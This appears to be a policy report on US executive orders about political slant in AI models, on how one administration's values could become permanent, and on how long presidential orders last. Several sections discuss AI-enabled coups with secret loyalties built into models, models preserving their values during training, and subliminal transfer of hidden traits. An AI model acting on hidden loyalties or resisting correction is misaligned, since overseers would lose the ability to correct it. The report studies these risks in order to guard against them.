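Customer demand gives companies with customers in both parties a reason to reduce slant even without an order. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instructed models to be neutral, users, especially Republicans, perceived less left-leaning bias, and users were more satisfied with the answers. But users also like models that agree with them, so a company can please both sides by letting its model adapt to each user. Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment suggests that models already do some of this.

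Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions Trump's order in its post. OpenAI describes months of work, and Anthropic says it has trained Claude to be politically balanced since early 2024 and has reported bias tests since February 2025. But companies have an interest in presenting neutrality as their own idea. Fortune (2025) connected Anthropic's post to the administration's campaign against "woke AI", and both posts appeared between the order and OMB's guidance, when vendors had good reason to prepare evidence. So the order may have influenced what companies chose to measure and publish more than it changed their models.

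### What a study of the order would need

To measure any change, researchers would need models' answers to the same questions from before and after July 2025. They can now collect the earlier answers only from old versions that developers still offer. Metaxa and Engler therefore call for continuous monitoring, and their project AI Watchman questions models on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer questions about abortion. The rate returned to normal a week later. A yearly test would have missed that change, but the weekly record cannot show that the debate caused it.

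To get at the cause, the study would need a comparison group, such as developers that do not sell to the US government. The researcher would subtract the change in that group from the change among federal vendors:

effect = (vendors after − vendors before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose the share of one-sided left-leaning answers fell from 60% to 50% among federal vendors and from 60% to 56% among other developers. The order's estimated effect would be a reduction of 6 percentage points. This assumes both groups would have changed by the same amount without the order, which is doubtful because there are only a few large developers and they copy one another. If the order also led companies outside the federal market to change their models, the estimate would understate its effect.

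A researcher could help isolate the effect of Trump's order by comparing topics, since the order mentions race, sex and related concepts but not taxes. If answers about systemic racism changed after July 2025 and answers about taxes did not, the order would be a more plausible cause than a general drift. The researcher would also need to vary the asker's stated politics and test each model with and without its system prompt. The exact model version also matters because *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026) found that biases in OpenAI's GPT models both persisted and changed across updates.

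Even a well-designed study could not easily separate the order's effect from that of the informal pressure around it. Internal documents, such as an email telling engineers to change a model's answers on race before a federal bid, would be better evidence of motive than another questionnaire. Congressional committees can subpoena such records.

### Separate versions for the government

Public tests would also miss a change that a vendor made only for federal customers. Companies already had separate government products before Trump's order. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov in January 2025, mainly so that agencies could run ChatGPT in their own secure cloud accounts. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov models for national-security customers, adapted to refuse less often when working with classified material. Neither company presented its product as politically different, and OMB's guidance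 exempts national security systems. But Claude Gov shows that a developer can change a model's behaviour for the government without changing the public version.

A vendor or agency could adjust a model's political slant even more simply, by adding to a federal system prompt an instruction like the one that made answers seem more neutral to users in 2025. Anthropic lets customers who build on Claude through its API configure the model to reflect their own values, within its usage policy.

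## How one administration's values could become permanent

An instruction in a federal system prompt lasts until someone deletes it. For one administration's values to outlast every later election, AI systems would have to become far more capable than today's chatbots and take over much of the work that people now do in government. Before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, researchers had already described how this could happen. They mostly considered dictators and world governments, so their argument only partly fits a president with a four-year term.

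### How the argument developed

In *AGI and Lock-in* (October 2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), with most of the world's economic and military power behind it, could pursue the same goals for millions of years. They assumed that developers would build AGI, meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work a person can, and would learn to make it reliably pursue a chosen goal. Past regimes changed because rulers died, successors wanted other things and officials reinterpreted old instructions. Software avoids these problems because its operators can copy it exactly, keep the copies in several places and use them to repair one another. They claimed only that this kind of lock-in was technically feasible, and said little about whether anyone would try it.

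The philosopher William MacAskill brought the idea of value lock-in to a wider public in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compared the present to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape only until it cools. He argued from history that people who gain power tend to use it against rival beliefs. One of his examples is Mary I of England, who had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. She reigned for 44 years and England stayed Protestant, so in that case the reversals ended with a ruler who held power long enough for her changes to last. MacAskill wanted humanity to keep many moral views alive while it worked out which were right, rather than have well-meaning people lock in their own values first.

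He returned to the subject in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he answers the objection that the effects of any choice wash out over time, as they always have. A roulette ball is unpredictable while the wheel spins, he replies, but it still ends up in one slot. He then describes how a government with AGI could make a constitution permanent:

- train an AGI to understand the constitution and to treat enforcing it as its goal;
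- give the AGI the means of enforcement, for example by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution;
- store copies of the AGI's weights in several places;
- reload the original from time to time, to check that later versions still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. His main example is a single dominant world power, but he thinks one country could do the same within its borders. The result would last if the country's share of world power stayed stable.

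MacAskill also argues that the point of no return could come before any of this technology exists. Suppose a government can secure its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure 20 more, and then uses those 20 to secure another 40. After three rounds it has 70 years, and the total keeps growing. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It depends on each period securing a longer one. If each secured only half as much time as the last, the total would never exceed 20 years. The odds of surviving each round must also improve, because a government with a constant 90% chance has less than an even chance of surviving seven. A US president would find even the first round difficult, since he would have to stay past the constitutional limit of two terms or hand over to someone who shared his aims.

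MacAskill writes that he is not confident such events will occur. He estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be. Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century in history, yet in *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that choices made this century could have lasting effects, but finds no evidence that anyone can predict whether those effects will be good. That objection matters for deciding what to do about lock-in, but an administration's values could become permanent even if no one foresaw the consequences.

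*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster route. Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems did their jobs, a leader would need far fewer people. The paper identifies three dangers: a head of government could openly make the state's AI loyal to himself, someone could build in a secret loyalty, or a small group could keep the most capable systems for its own use. *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with Davidson, gives an estimated 10% chance of such a coup over the next 30 years. That figure is a judgement about technology that does not yet exist, so it has no track record to support it. Even after a coup, the ruler's values would become permanent only if he stayed in power.

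### The route from a directive to lock-in

None of these works is about executive orders on AI. For a directive such as Executive Order 14319 to end in lock-in, four things would have to happen:

1. The directive shapes a model's values.
2. That model gains a decisive role in government or in AI research.
3. Its successors inherit the values.
4. Later governments cannot change the values, or choose not to.

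The route fails if any of its four links fails. If each link had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole route would have about a 6% chance of succeeding. Nobody has measured the real odds. A president who controlled the government's AI directly, as in *AI-Enabled Coups*, could also skip the first link, because he could set the system's values without a purchasing rule.

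### Whether a directive shapes a model's values

So far, the link between presidential orders and models' political answers looks weak. The mainstream models' answers hardly changed after Trump's order, and Grok's changed because its owner wanted them to. Developers may also not know what to adjust, since *PoliticsBench* (2026) describes a limited understanding of where political bias comes from. A vendor under pressure might therefore train its model to avoid a few phrases about race without changing its broader tendencies.

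An administration can also get the values it wants by changing vendors. Trump's ban on Claude changed which models federal employees could use, though it didn't alter any model. If an administration did this often enough, the models used in government would come to reflect its preferences.

A model's opinions matter less for lock-in than whose instructions it follows. A system that runs background checks, drafts regulations and monitors officials' messages could keep a president in office if it put the president's wishes above a court order, whereas a chatbot's left or right lean on gun control would not. Neither Biden's order nor Trump's told developers whose instructions a model should put first, so the directives have mostly dealt with opinions, the less dangerous kind of value.

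### Whether one model gains a decisive role

No model is close to having a decisive role in government. Agencies can buy from several developers, and OMB requires human review and appeals, where appropriate, for people harmed by high-impact uses of AI. Trump's planned portal, America.gov, could give one system a very large audience, but supplying information is different from controlling the police or benefit payments.

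A model could also come to do most of the work of designing its successor. Its values could then affect thousands of small decisions, such as which training examples to keep and which of two answers to reward. But developers do this work with internal models, and federal purchasing terms apply to the models they sell. A directive would affect the internal models only if a company trained both kinds the same way, or if the government pressured the company as a whole.

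### Whether successors inherit the values

Developers often train new models partly on text that older ones wrote. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a "teacher", usually to get a smaller and cheaper product. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) uses the term "bias inheritance" for cases where a biased model writes biased training text and the next model learns the bias or even exaggerates it. A careful developer can find and remove the bias if it is visible in the text.

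Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that traits can also pass from one model to another through unrelated text, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved an animal, such as the owl, and had it produce lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the animal and trained a student model on the rest. The student then named that animal as its favourite more often.

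In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to politicians. Each teacher model was instructed to love one person, then continued lists of random numbers 30,000 times. The researchers discarded badly formatted lists, kept 10,000 and trained the student model on them. For comparison, they trained another student on numbers from a model without the instruction.

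With Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, the student trained on the pro-Trump teacher's numbers mentioned Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the comparison student. Qwen students had previously refused to name a favourite politician 20–25% of the time, and after training they refused less often. Across the experiments, preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral. None of these experiments tested whether a student had a consistent political outlook, which involves much more than naming a favourite politician.

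Inspecting the training text may not reveal such a trait. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred pandas from ordinary ones, it did barely better than guessing. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found the same kind of transfer through ordinary prose paraphrased by a teacher. A student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was about something else, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. Developers can instead try to trace the effect to particular training examples and remove them. According to *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), targeting only 10% of the examples sometimes eliminated much of the effect, but the approach did not work consistently. The most effective method needed other versions of the teacher for comparison,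 and an inspector who did not know what to look for would probably not have them.

The hidden channel may, however, result from how researchers trained the students. Most of them used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student, trained with a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT, named wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the same prompt and in 0.9% with a prompt identifying it as Qwen.

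*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in all eight of its new tasks, but those experiments also used LoRA, so the result does not settle the matter. OpenAI has not disclosed how its fine-tuning service worked, so it is unclear whether the same explanation covers Cloud and colleagues' results with OpenAI's models. Most of the evidence also comes from student models that started as copies of their teachers, and attempts to pass traits between different models have had mixed results. Training a successor from scratch would probably prevent this kind of transfer, though the developer could still pass on a slant that was visible in the text.

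Deliberate corrections are easy to lose in distillation, where a student model is trained to imitate a teacher model. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested eight methods of making a model rely less on misleading patterns in its data. The students often relied on those patterns more than their teachers did, and the corrections survived best when the two models were similar in size. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that a student can perform well yet differ from its teacher in other ways, including social bias. So if a vendor corrected a model's slant to satisfy one administration, the correction might not carry over to the smaller model that replaced it.

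The most dependable way for a company to pass values from one model to the next is to do it openly, by training each model on the same written specification and rewarding the same kinds of answers. People make that decision again for each model and can change it at any time. They would lose some of that control if they let AI systems write the specification and choose the training data, so inherited values become a more serious problem as models do more of the AI research.

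### Whether later governments could change the values

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that post-training changes a model only superficially and that further training tends to return it to what it learned first. They call this elasticity. Their theory compares a large dataset from pre-training with a small one from post-training, and asks what happens to the model's fit to each when someone adds a little new training. Fit here means how well the model predicts, and could therefore compress, the text in the dataset. Roughly, they find:

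loss of fit to post-training data ≈ *k* × loss of fit to pre-training data

where *k* is the size of the pre-training data divided by the size of the post-training data. If the first set is 1,000 times larger, a small amount of new training does on the order of 1,000 times more damage to what the model learned in post-training. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further.

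In the experiments, performance fell quickly under further training, then levelled off as the model approached its pre-training behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training data. The formula assumes, among other simplifications, that the datasets are independent and follow a particular statistical distribution, so it describes a tendency and cannot predict how a given commercial model will behave.

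This mostly makes it hard for a president to lock in his values. A vendor that makes its model neutral, or equitable, will normally do so in post-training, and on this theory later training easily undoes that. The attitudes the model learned in pretraining are harder to remove. No president chose those attitudes, and any president who disliked them would face the same difficulty.

Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through the stages of post-training. They found that training a model to imitate example answers generally established its values, and that later training on people's preferences between answers rarely changed them. A new administration that asked a vendor to adjust only the last stage might therefore see little difference, though the vendor could still repeat the earlier one.

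Other experiments suggest that changing a model's slant takes little money or data. In 2023 David Rozado trained an OpenAI model to give right-leaning answers for less than $300. Van der Weijden and colleagues used 10,000 lists of numbers to change which politician a small model preferred. These results are compatible with elasticity, since a model whose post-training is easily undone should also be easy to push in a new direction. Making the change consistent is harder, as Gab found when its conservative chatbot kept making left-leaning arguments.

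Researchers have also found that a model may, in some circumstances, act to preserve its existing values during training.

For current models, a later government's main problem would be access. It would need the weights or a cooperative developer, skilled staff and enough computing power. It might also have these means and not want to use them. MacAskill stresses that lock-in can consist of powerful people who could change course but never do. Suppose a president left behind a system that monitored officials and obeyed whoever held the presidency. His successor might replace its political instructions on the first day but keep its obedience, because it was now useful to him. Power would then stay concentrated even if the system's political opinions changed with each president.

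### Objections to the argument

The purchasing rules now in force contain too little to lock in. OMB asks vendors for a handful of documents, and GSA's final clause asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. MacAskill would reply that a society can start by fixing a few minimal norms and then move to more extensive lock-in. A single rule about obedience would also be enough to do harm. GSA's March draft came closest to such a rule by banning refusals that stem from a vendor's own policies, but GSA dropped that term three months later. If a future administration revived the term and made it last, the purchasing rules would contain enough to lock in.

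Developers also have customers all over the world and in both parties, and would lose some of them if they built their products around one president's views. A company can avoid this by making a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. That would let an administration's values into the models that agencies use, and make it easier for a favoured model to gain influence in government. But it would be harder for those values to spread, because the models that do the company's research and help train its next generation would not have them unless the company used the government version for that work too.

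Competition between developers is a stronger protection. Several American companies sell leading models, which differ noticeably in how they handle politics, so a president would have to influence all of them or help one to win. MacAskill expects that AI that speeds up its own improvement could turn a small lead into a decisive one. He has countries in mind, but the same reasoning applies to companies. That a small lead would grow this way is conjecture, since nobody has observed the process from start to finish. A government could also create a decisive lead by merging the leading projects on national security grounds, or by reserving the most capable systems for itself. While several developers remain close in capability, one administration is unlikely to fix the values of all their models through contracts alone. The more serious danger is direct control of a single dominant system, which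 would have little to do with rules about DEI or equity.

### What would keep reversal possible

A later government can't correct instructions or traits it doesn't know about. If the government published the specification and system prompt of every model it used for important decisions, with dated records of every change, Congress and the public could compare the instructions with the model's behaviour, and a new president would know which instructions he had inherited. Publication would not expose a hidden loyalty or a trait passed on from another model through innocent-looking training data. For that, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced the training data and testing that model directly.

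The government would also need to be able to retrain or replace its models. Van der Weijden and colleagues could not repeat the main experiments by Cloud and colleagues because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for the models involved. A government that had built its benefit system around one company's model could face the same problem, particularly because OMB advises agencies not to demand weights. Its contracts could require the vendor to keep the version from before post-training, so that a new administration could start without the old one's changes. Agencies could keep a second supplier and enough experienced staff to do the work if they had to switch a system off. If the government had stored the backup copies that MacAskill describes as a tool of enforcement, it could also restore an earlier version.

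*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers design AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. A system designed to follow the law would not help a president who ignored an election result, whereas one designed to obey the president might. It also matters which version of the law the system follows. MacAskill's AGI, which its operators check against a stored original, would keep enforcing an old text as the original AGI interpreted it. A system that followed current law, as set by Congress and the courts, would change when they changed the law.

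When the law is unclear, the president's lawyers are usually the first to interpret it for the executive branch. An AI system that accepted whatever they called lawful would in practice be loyal to whoever is president. To avoid that, its designers would have to make it follow court rulings over the White House's interpretation and stop work on any order a judge had blocked.

MacAskill thinks the American founders may turn out to have achieved lock-in, because some of their liberal values have survived in modified form for over 250 years and could one day guide AGI. Those values don't belong to any single administration, and the Constitution that contains them can be amended. An AI system built to uphold the Constitution would have to accept new amendments, including ones the system's designers would have opposed.

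## What a change of president undoes and what it leaves

The party in the White House changed at 11 of the 19 presidential elections from 1952 to 2024. A party that had held the presidency for a single term kept it in seven of ten elections, while a party that had held it for longer lost in eight of nine. No party has held the White House for more than twelve consecutive years since 1953, and the last three elections all brought a change. A president who issues a directive on AI can therefore expect a president from the other party to inherit it fairly soon, though not necessarily at the next election.

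### How long executive orders last

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, examined which executive orders presidents revoked from 1937 to 2013. The study used survival analysis, which estimates the chance that an order ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. In Thrower's theory, that risk depends on both the order's fixed features and the later political climate. The risk is higher when the sitting president disagrees with the one who signed the order, and lower when the president who signed it faced a Congress controlled by the other party and had to compromise. According to *Why Revoking Trump’s Executive Orders Isn’t Enough To Undo Their Effects* (2021), Thrower also found that longer-lived orders tended to come from popular presidents and to be consistent with existing law.

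Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, repeated Thrower's study with later data and corrected some errors, including 65 orders whose revocation the original data credited to the wrong president. Several results depended on which other factors they included, so the same political condition could appear to shorten an order's life, lengthen it or make no clear difference. Disagreement between presidents was the most robust predictor. A single order from 1986 also accounts for about 23% of all the revocations Thrower counted. In it, President Reagan revoked more than 360 old orders, which the White House described as "obsolete or inactive".

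Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents had never revoked 74% of the non-ceremonial orders issued since 1937. An order had an 11% chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the issuing president's party controlled Congress when he signed the order. Presidents from the issuing president's own party made most of the revocations, and in 29% of cases the president revoked his own order.

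These averages are a poor guide to disputed orders, because most orders deal with routine administration. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama’s executive orders* (2017) notes that the few orders that set policy are the ones that keep changing. For example, President Carter replaced Nixon's rules on classified documents with more open ones, Reagan tightened them, Clinton loosened them, and George W. Bush and Obama each changed them again.

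New presidents have also begun to revoke far more orders, and sooner. The figures below for 2001 to 2017 come from *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on changes to executive orders, and the later ones come from Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*.

| New president | Period | Predecessor's orders revoked |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | First year, 2001 | 25 |
| Barack Obama | First year, 2009 | 9 |
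| Donald Trump | First year, 2017 | 11 |
| Joe Biden | First 100 days, 2021 | 42 |
| Donald Trump | January and February 2025 | 91 |

Lawfare reports that in 2025 Trump revoked not only orders by Biden but also President Johnson's 1965 order against employment discrimination by federal contractors. That order had survived eight changes of party in the White House, so even a long-standing order can be revoked.

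Revoking an order does not always undo its results. Lowande and Poznansky distinguish a policy, which says what the government should do, from an outcome, which is what happened. President Biden paused construction of Trump's wall on the Mexican border, but miles of it still stand, and stopping the work meant cancelling contracts and changing the government's position in court cases. Orders that release, move, alter or designate government property or staff tend to leave lasting outcomes like these. Presidents revoked 21% of them, compared with 30% of other orders. Lowande and Poznansky think successors gain less from revoking an order whose results will remain.

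Such orders made up most of those issued before the early 1950s, but only about one in five since Reagan took office. The typical modern order starts a process or changes a rule inside the executive branch, and a later president can easily reverse it.

### The Mexico City policy

The closest precedent for Executive Order 14319 is the Mexico City policy, which the Reagan administration presented at a conference in that city in 1984. Under the policy, foreign organisations could receive American family-planning money only if they did not perform or promote abortion as a method of family planning, even with money from other donors. Like the order on AI, it used a condition on federal money to influence what private organisations do and say.

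Every change of party since then has reversed it. Clinton cancelled the policy in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, Obama cancelled it in 2009, Trump restored it in 2017, Biden cancelled it in 2021 and Trump restored it again in 2025. According to *The Mexico City Policy* (2017, last updated February 2026), an explainer by the health-policy organisation KFF, the policy has been in effect for 23 of the past 42 years. Congress has imposed a version of it only once, for one year under Clinton, in a deal on American debts to the United Nations.

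The policy became broader, not more moderate, as presidents revoked and reinstated it. KFF (2026) estimates that it covered $300–500 million in aid under Reagan and George H. W. Bush and $400–600 million under George W. Bush. In his first term, Trump extended it to most global health aid, or $7.3 billion. In January 2026 his administration extended it again, to most non-military foreign aid, which KFF puts at $39.8 billion. The actual amount may be lower because the administration has also cut foreign aid.

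The 2026 version of the 42-year-old abortion rule also bans promoting "gender ideology" and "discriminatory equity ideology", which covers DEI. So the administration is now using the rule against the same ideas it named in its order on language models.

Earlier presidents mostly used memoranda to set the policy, but Trump's State Department issued the new version as three final rules in the Federal Register. The Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that campaigns for abortion rights, says the government typically reserves this process for domestic policy. A future president who opposes the policy will probably have to withdraw the rules as well as Trump's memorandum, which may take longer than withdrawing the memorandum alone. Democrats also want a more lasting change, and in April 2026 they introduced a bill to overturn the policy by statute, according to New Lines Institute's *Federal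 Attacks on Gender*.

The Helms Amendment shows why both parties might prefer a statute. Congress passed it in 1973 to prohibit the use of American aid to pay for abortion as a method of family planning. It has remained in force under ten presidents, including every Democrat who cancelled the Mexico City policy. The two measures concern the same subject and divide the parties in much the same way, but a president cannot repeal the Helms Amendment without Congress.

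### What happened after the reversals

*Potential Impacts of Roe v. Wade repeal on Sexual and Reproductive Health* summarises a study of the Mexico City policy's effects in several African countries. The study found that abortions in affected countries rose while the policy was in force, as fewer women used modern contraception and more became pregnant. The pattern reversed after the president cancelled the policy. This reversal is stronger evidence that the policy caused the changes than a single before-and-after comparison would be, because any other cause would have had to change at the same times. It also suggests that the effect on these rates was temporary, although a later president could not undo what had already happened to the women concerned.

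Sully, Shiferaw and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of the Trump Administration's Expanded Global Gag Rule Policy*, followed health facilities in Ethiopia from 2017 to 2020. After the policy took effect there, the share of facilities offering family planning through mobile outreach visits fell by 13.1 percentage points, and the share using community health volunteers fell by 5.6 points. Contraceptive shortages became more common. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in Ethiopia may have contributed. Sully works for the Guttmacher Institute.

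A study of Uganda, *Investigating the early impact of the Trump Administration’s Global Gag Rule*, describes two ways the policy could reduce services. An organisation that refuses the condition loses US funding and may have to dismiss staff or close programmes. One that accepts it may become so cautious that it also drops services the policy allows, which the study calls a "chilling effect". A new president can restore the funding quickly, but a clinic that lost staff still has to hire and train replacements, and a cautious manager may reasonably expect the rule to return in four or eight years.

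The same thing can happen inside government. In *Why Revoking Trump's Executive Orders Isn't Enough To Undo Their Effects*, the immigration researcher Michele Waslin says Trump's first term changed how agencies viewed immigrants, so officials also slowed legal immigration. She thought Biden would have to rebuild those agencies as well as revoke the orders. An AI vendor could have a similar problem if it rewrote its instructions for the people who rate a model's answers and trained new staff on them. Revoking Executive Order 14319 would remove the vendor's reason for the change, but the company would still have to decide to change the instructions back.

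### Policies that persist after close votes

Laws last much longer than orders, even when they barely pass. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced the history of more than 800 state policies that voters narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900. If a policy passes with 50.5% of the vote in one place and fails with 49.5% in another, opinion is almost the same in both, so any later difference probably results from the vote itself. Approval made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later. He found similar persistence in legislation passed by Congress.

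This weakens the argument that any unpopular rule will eventually disappear. To repeal a law, its opponents need a majority and must also persuade that majority to spend time on the subject. A narrow victory for one side can therefore determine policy for generations. Freitas-Groff's results suggest that if Congress had passed equity requirements in 2021, when Democrats controlled both chambers, or DEI restrictions in 2025, when Republicans did, the law might well have outlasted several changes of president.

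He also found that policies persisted less when they directly affected many people or received a lot of news coverage before the vote. The order against "woke AI" has received plenty of coverage. A technical standard for testing models or a default setting in government software attracts much less coverage, so it may survive longer.

### Why alternation can restrain a president, or provoke him

The expectation of losing office can make a government more moderate. In 1988 the economist Alberto Alesina described two parties that want different policies and care about what happens when the other governs. If they compete only once, neither can credibly promise to govern moderately, because the winner can do what it wants. If they expect to compete repeatedly, each can moderate its policy on the understanding that the other will too. A party that breaks this understanding gets its preferred policy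 now but suffers its rival's preferred policy later.

In 2000, Avinash Dixit, Gene Grossman and Faruk Gul studied a related case in which the governing party divides benefits between its own supporters and the opposition's. It can give the opposition a share in the hope of receiving one when it loses power. Politicians in both models need not be generous, but they must care enough about the years they will spend out of office.

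Evidence from Congress gives this theory little support. *Credibility and Policy Convergence* examined votes in the House of Representatives from 1946 to 1994. If members moderate their positions to win elections, a large change in their chances of winning should change how they vote. The study isolated such changes by using very close elections, where the winner is almost a matter of luck. The results fit better with members simply voting for the policies they prefer. Presidents may behave differently, since one person can keep or break an understanding on a president's behalf.

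Economists have also shown how the prospect of defeat can encourage a government to bind its successors. In a 1989 paper, Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson considered a conservative government that expects a successor that wants to spend more. The conservatives may borrow more than they otherwise would, because the interest payments will leave the successor with less to spend. Alesina and Guido Tabellini reached a similar result in 1990 for parties that disagree about what to spend money on. The party in office borrows to pay for its own priorities while it can, and borrows more when it is more likely to lose office or disagrees more strongly with its rival.

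The political scientist Terry Moe applied this kind of reasoning to government agencies. A winning group knows that its opponents may later run the agency, so it protects its policy by writing detailed rules, deadlines and procedures into the agency's design, even if these make the agency worse at its job. If the group has to compromise with its opponents, they add obstacles of their own. An agency's design does not always protect it, though. Trump's administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development in 2025, more than 60 years after its creation.

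Whether a president prefers restraint or binding his successor depends partly on the tools he has. Debt can bind a successor because it remains after the borrower leaves office, but an executive order is a poor tool because the successor can cancel it. To bind his successor's policy on AI, a president would do better with a statute, a long contract that is expensive to end, or a system that later governments could not alter.

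### How a chance of permanence affects restraint

The following game is this report's own illustration and uses made-up numbers. Two parties compete for the presidency, and each has an even chance of winning every election. Each term, the party in office either shows restraint, which gives both parties a payoff of 0, or imposes its values on AI systems, which gives it a payoff of *g* and its rival a payoff of −*l*. Once either party imposes its values, neither shows restraint again. A payoff next term is worth *d* times as much as the same payoff now, where *d* is below 1.

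Suppose first that nothing can become permanent. If both parties keep showing restraint, each gets 0. A party that breaches gains *g* in the current term. From then on, whichever party wins will impose its values, so in each later term the first party has an even chance of gaining *g* or losing *l*. That gives it an average loss of (*l* − *g*)/2 per term. All the later terms together carry a weight of *d* + *d*² + *d*³ and so on, which adds up to *d*/(1 − *d*). The total value of a breach is therefore:

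*g* − [*d*/(1 − *d*)] × (*l* − *g*)/2

Restraint holds if this is no greater than 0. Multiplying by 1 − *d* removes the fraction and gives a simpler condition:

*g*(1 − *d*) − *d*(*l* − *g*)/2 ≤ 0

If *g* = 1, *l* = 3 and *d* = 0.8, the left-hand side is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so neither party gains from a breach.

Now suppose that in each term, after the governing party has chosen, the values in force become permanent with probability *p*. If the party has shown restraint, permanent restraint still gives both sides 0. If it has imposed its values and they become permanent, it receives *g* in this term and every later one, a total of *g*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying by 1 − *d*, as before, gives *g*.

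If the values do not become permanent this term, which has a chance of 1 − *p*, the party faces the same prospects as in the first version. Some later government's values may still become permanent, but since each party is equally likely to be that government, the average payoff stays the same. Restraint therefore holds if:

*pg* + (1 − *p*) × [*g*(1 − *d*) − *d*(*l* − *g*)/2] ≤ 0

With the numbers above, this becomes *p* − 0.6(1 − *p*) ≤ 0, or 1.6*p* ≤ 0.6. Restraint fails once *p* exceeds 0.375.

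That is a high threshold. A chance of 37.5% per term means a chance of about 61% that some set of values becomes permanent within two terms. But the threshold depends heavily on the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Restraint fails once *p* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.375 |
| The rival's values cost a party 2 instead of 3 | 0.17 |
| Parties care less about the future (*d* = 0.6) | 0.17 |
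| The party in office expects to win 60% of later elections | 0.22 |
| The rival's values cost a party 1, as much as its own would gain it | Restraint fails even if *p* is 0 |

Restraint would probably be harder to sustain in practice than in the example, which assumes that both parties agree on what counts as a breach and can always detect one. A president who pressured a company in private might escape punishment because the other party never found out. Ending restraint for good is also the harshest response available, and a milder one would deter less.

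The game leaves out Congress, the courts and the companies, all of which can prevent a president from imposing his values. It also treats *p* as fixed, although a president who imposed his values might try to make them permanent.

Uncertainty about when the values in force will become permanent also helps to keep restraint possible. If both parties knew in which term this would happen, the party in office during that term would impose its own values, since its rival could never retaliate. The party in office one term earlier would foresee this and have no reason to hold back either, and the same reasoning applies to every term before that.

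### What survived of the AI directives

Only one change of party has so far tested a broad presidential policy on AI, in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's directive, though much of the federal policy around it survived. The directive might have seemed fairly safe by Thrower's reasoning, because Biden signed it when Republicans controlled the House.

| Policy | Basis | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
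| Reports from developers of the largest models | Executive Order 14110 | Ended with the order |
| Equity as an aim of federal AI policy | Executive orders and OMB guidance | Ended within three months |
| Checks on AI that affects people's rights | OMB guidance | Trump's OMB kept most of them |
| Nine principles for federal AI | Trump's 2020 order | Biden kept them, and they remain in force |
| Laws against discrimination in hiring and housing | Statutes | Unchanged |

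The change of president removed the contested value almost immediately but left in place the procedures that either party might want and the laws that Congress had passed. This is fairly reassuring for anyone who worries about one administration's values becoming permanent, but the evidence comes from a single transfer of power and from tools that were easy to reverse.

Executive Order 14319 looks at least as vulnerable to revocation. Trump signed it when his party controlled both chambers of Congress, its content is openly ideological, and it transfers no property that a successor would have to recover. A Democratic president would very probably revoke it. By then OMB's guidance may have expired, and GSA's softened clause requires little neutrality.

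A successor might still keep the power that GSA's clause gives the government to test and suspend models, and use it against a different kind of content. In *Why Revoking Trump's Executive Orders Isn't Enough To Undo Their Effects*, Thrower explains why presidents often leave such powers in place: "If something gives presidents power, they'd generally like to hold on to it." A change of president is therefore more likely to remove a predecessor's values than the means of imposing them.

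Clear restraint is hard to find on either side. Biden did not regulate models' opinions, and Trump's order covers only the models that agencies buy. Both choices fit the kind of understanding Alesina described, but they also have simpler explanations. Biden's officials were mostly concerned with other risks, and presidents have little legal power over private models.

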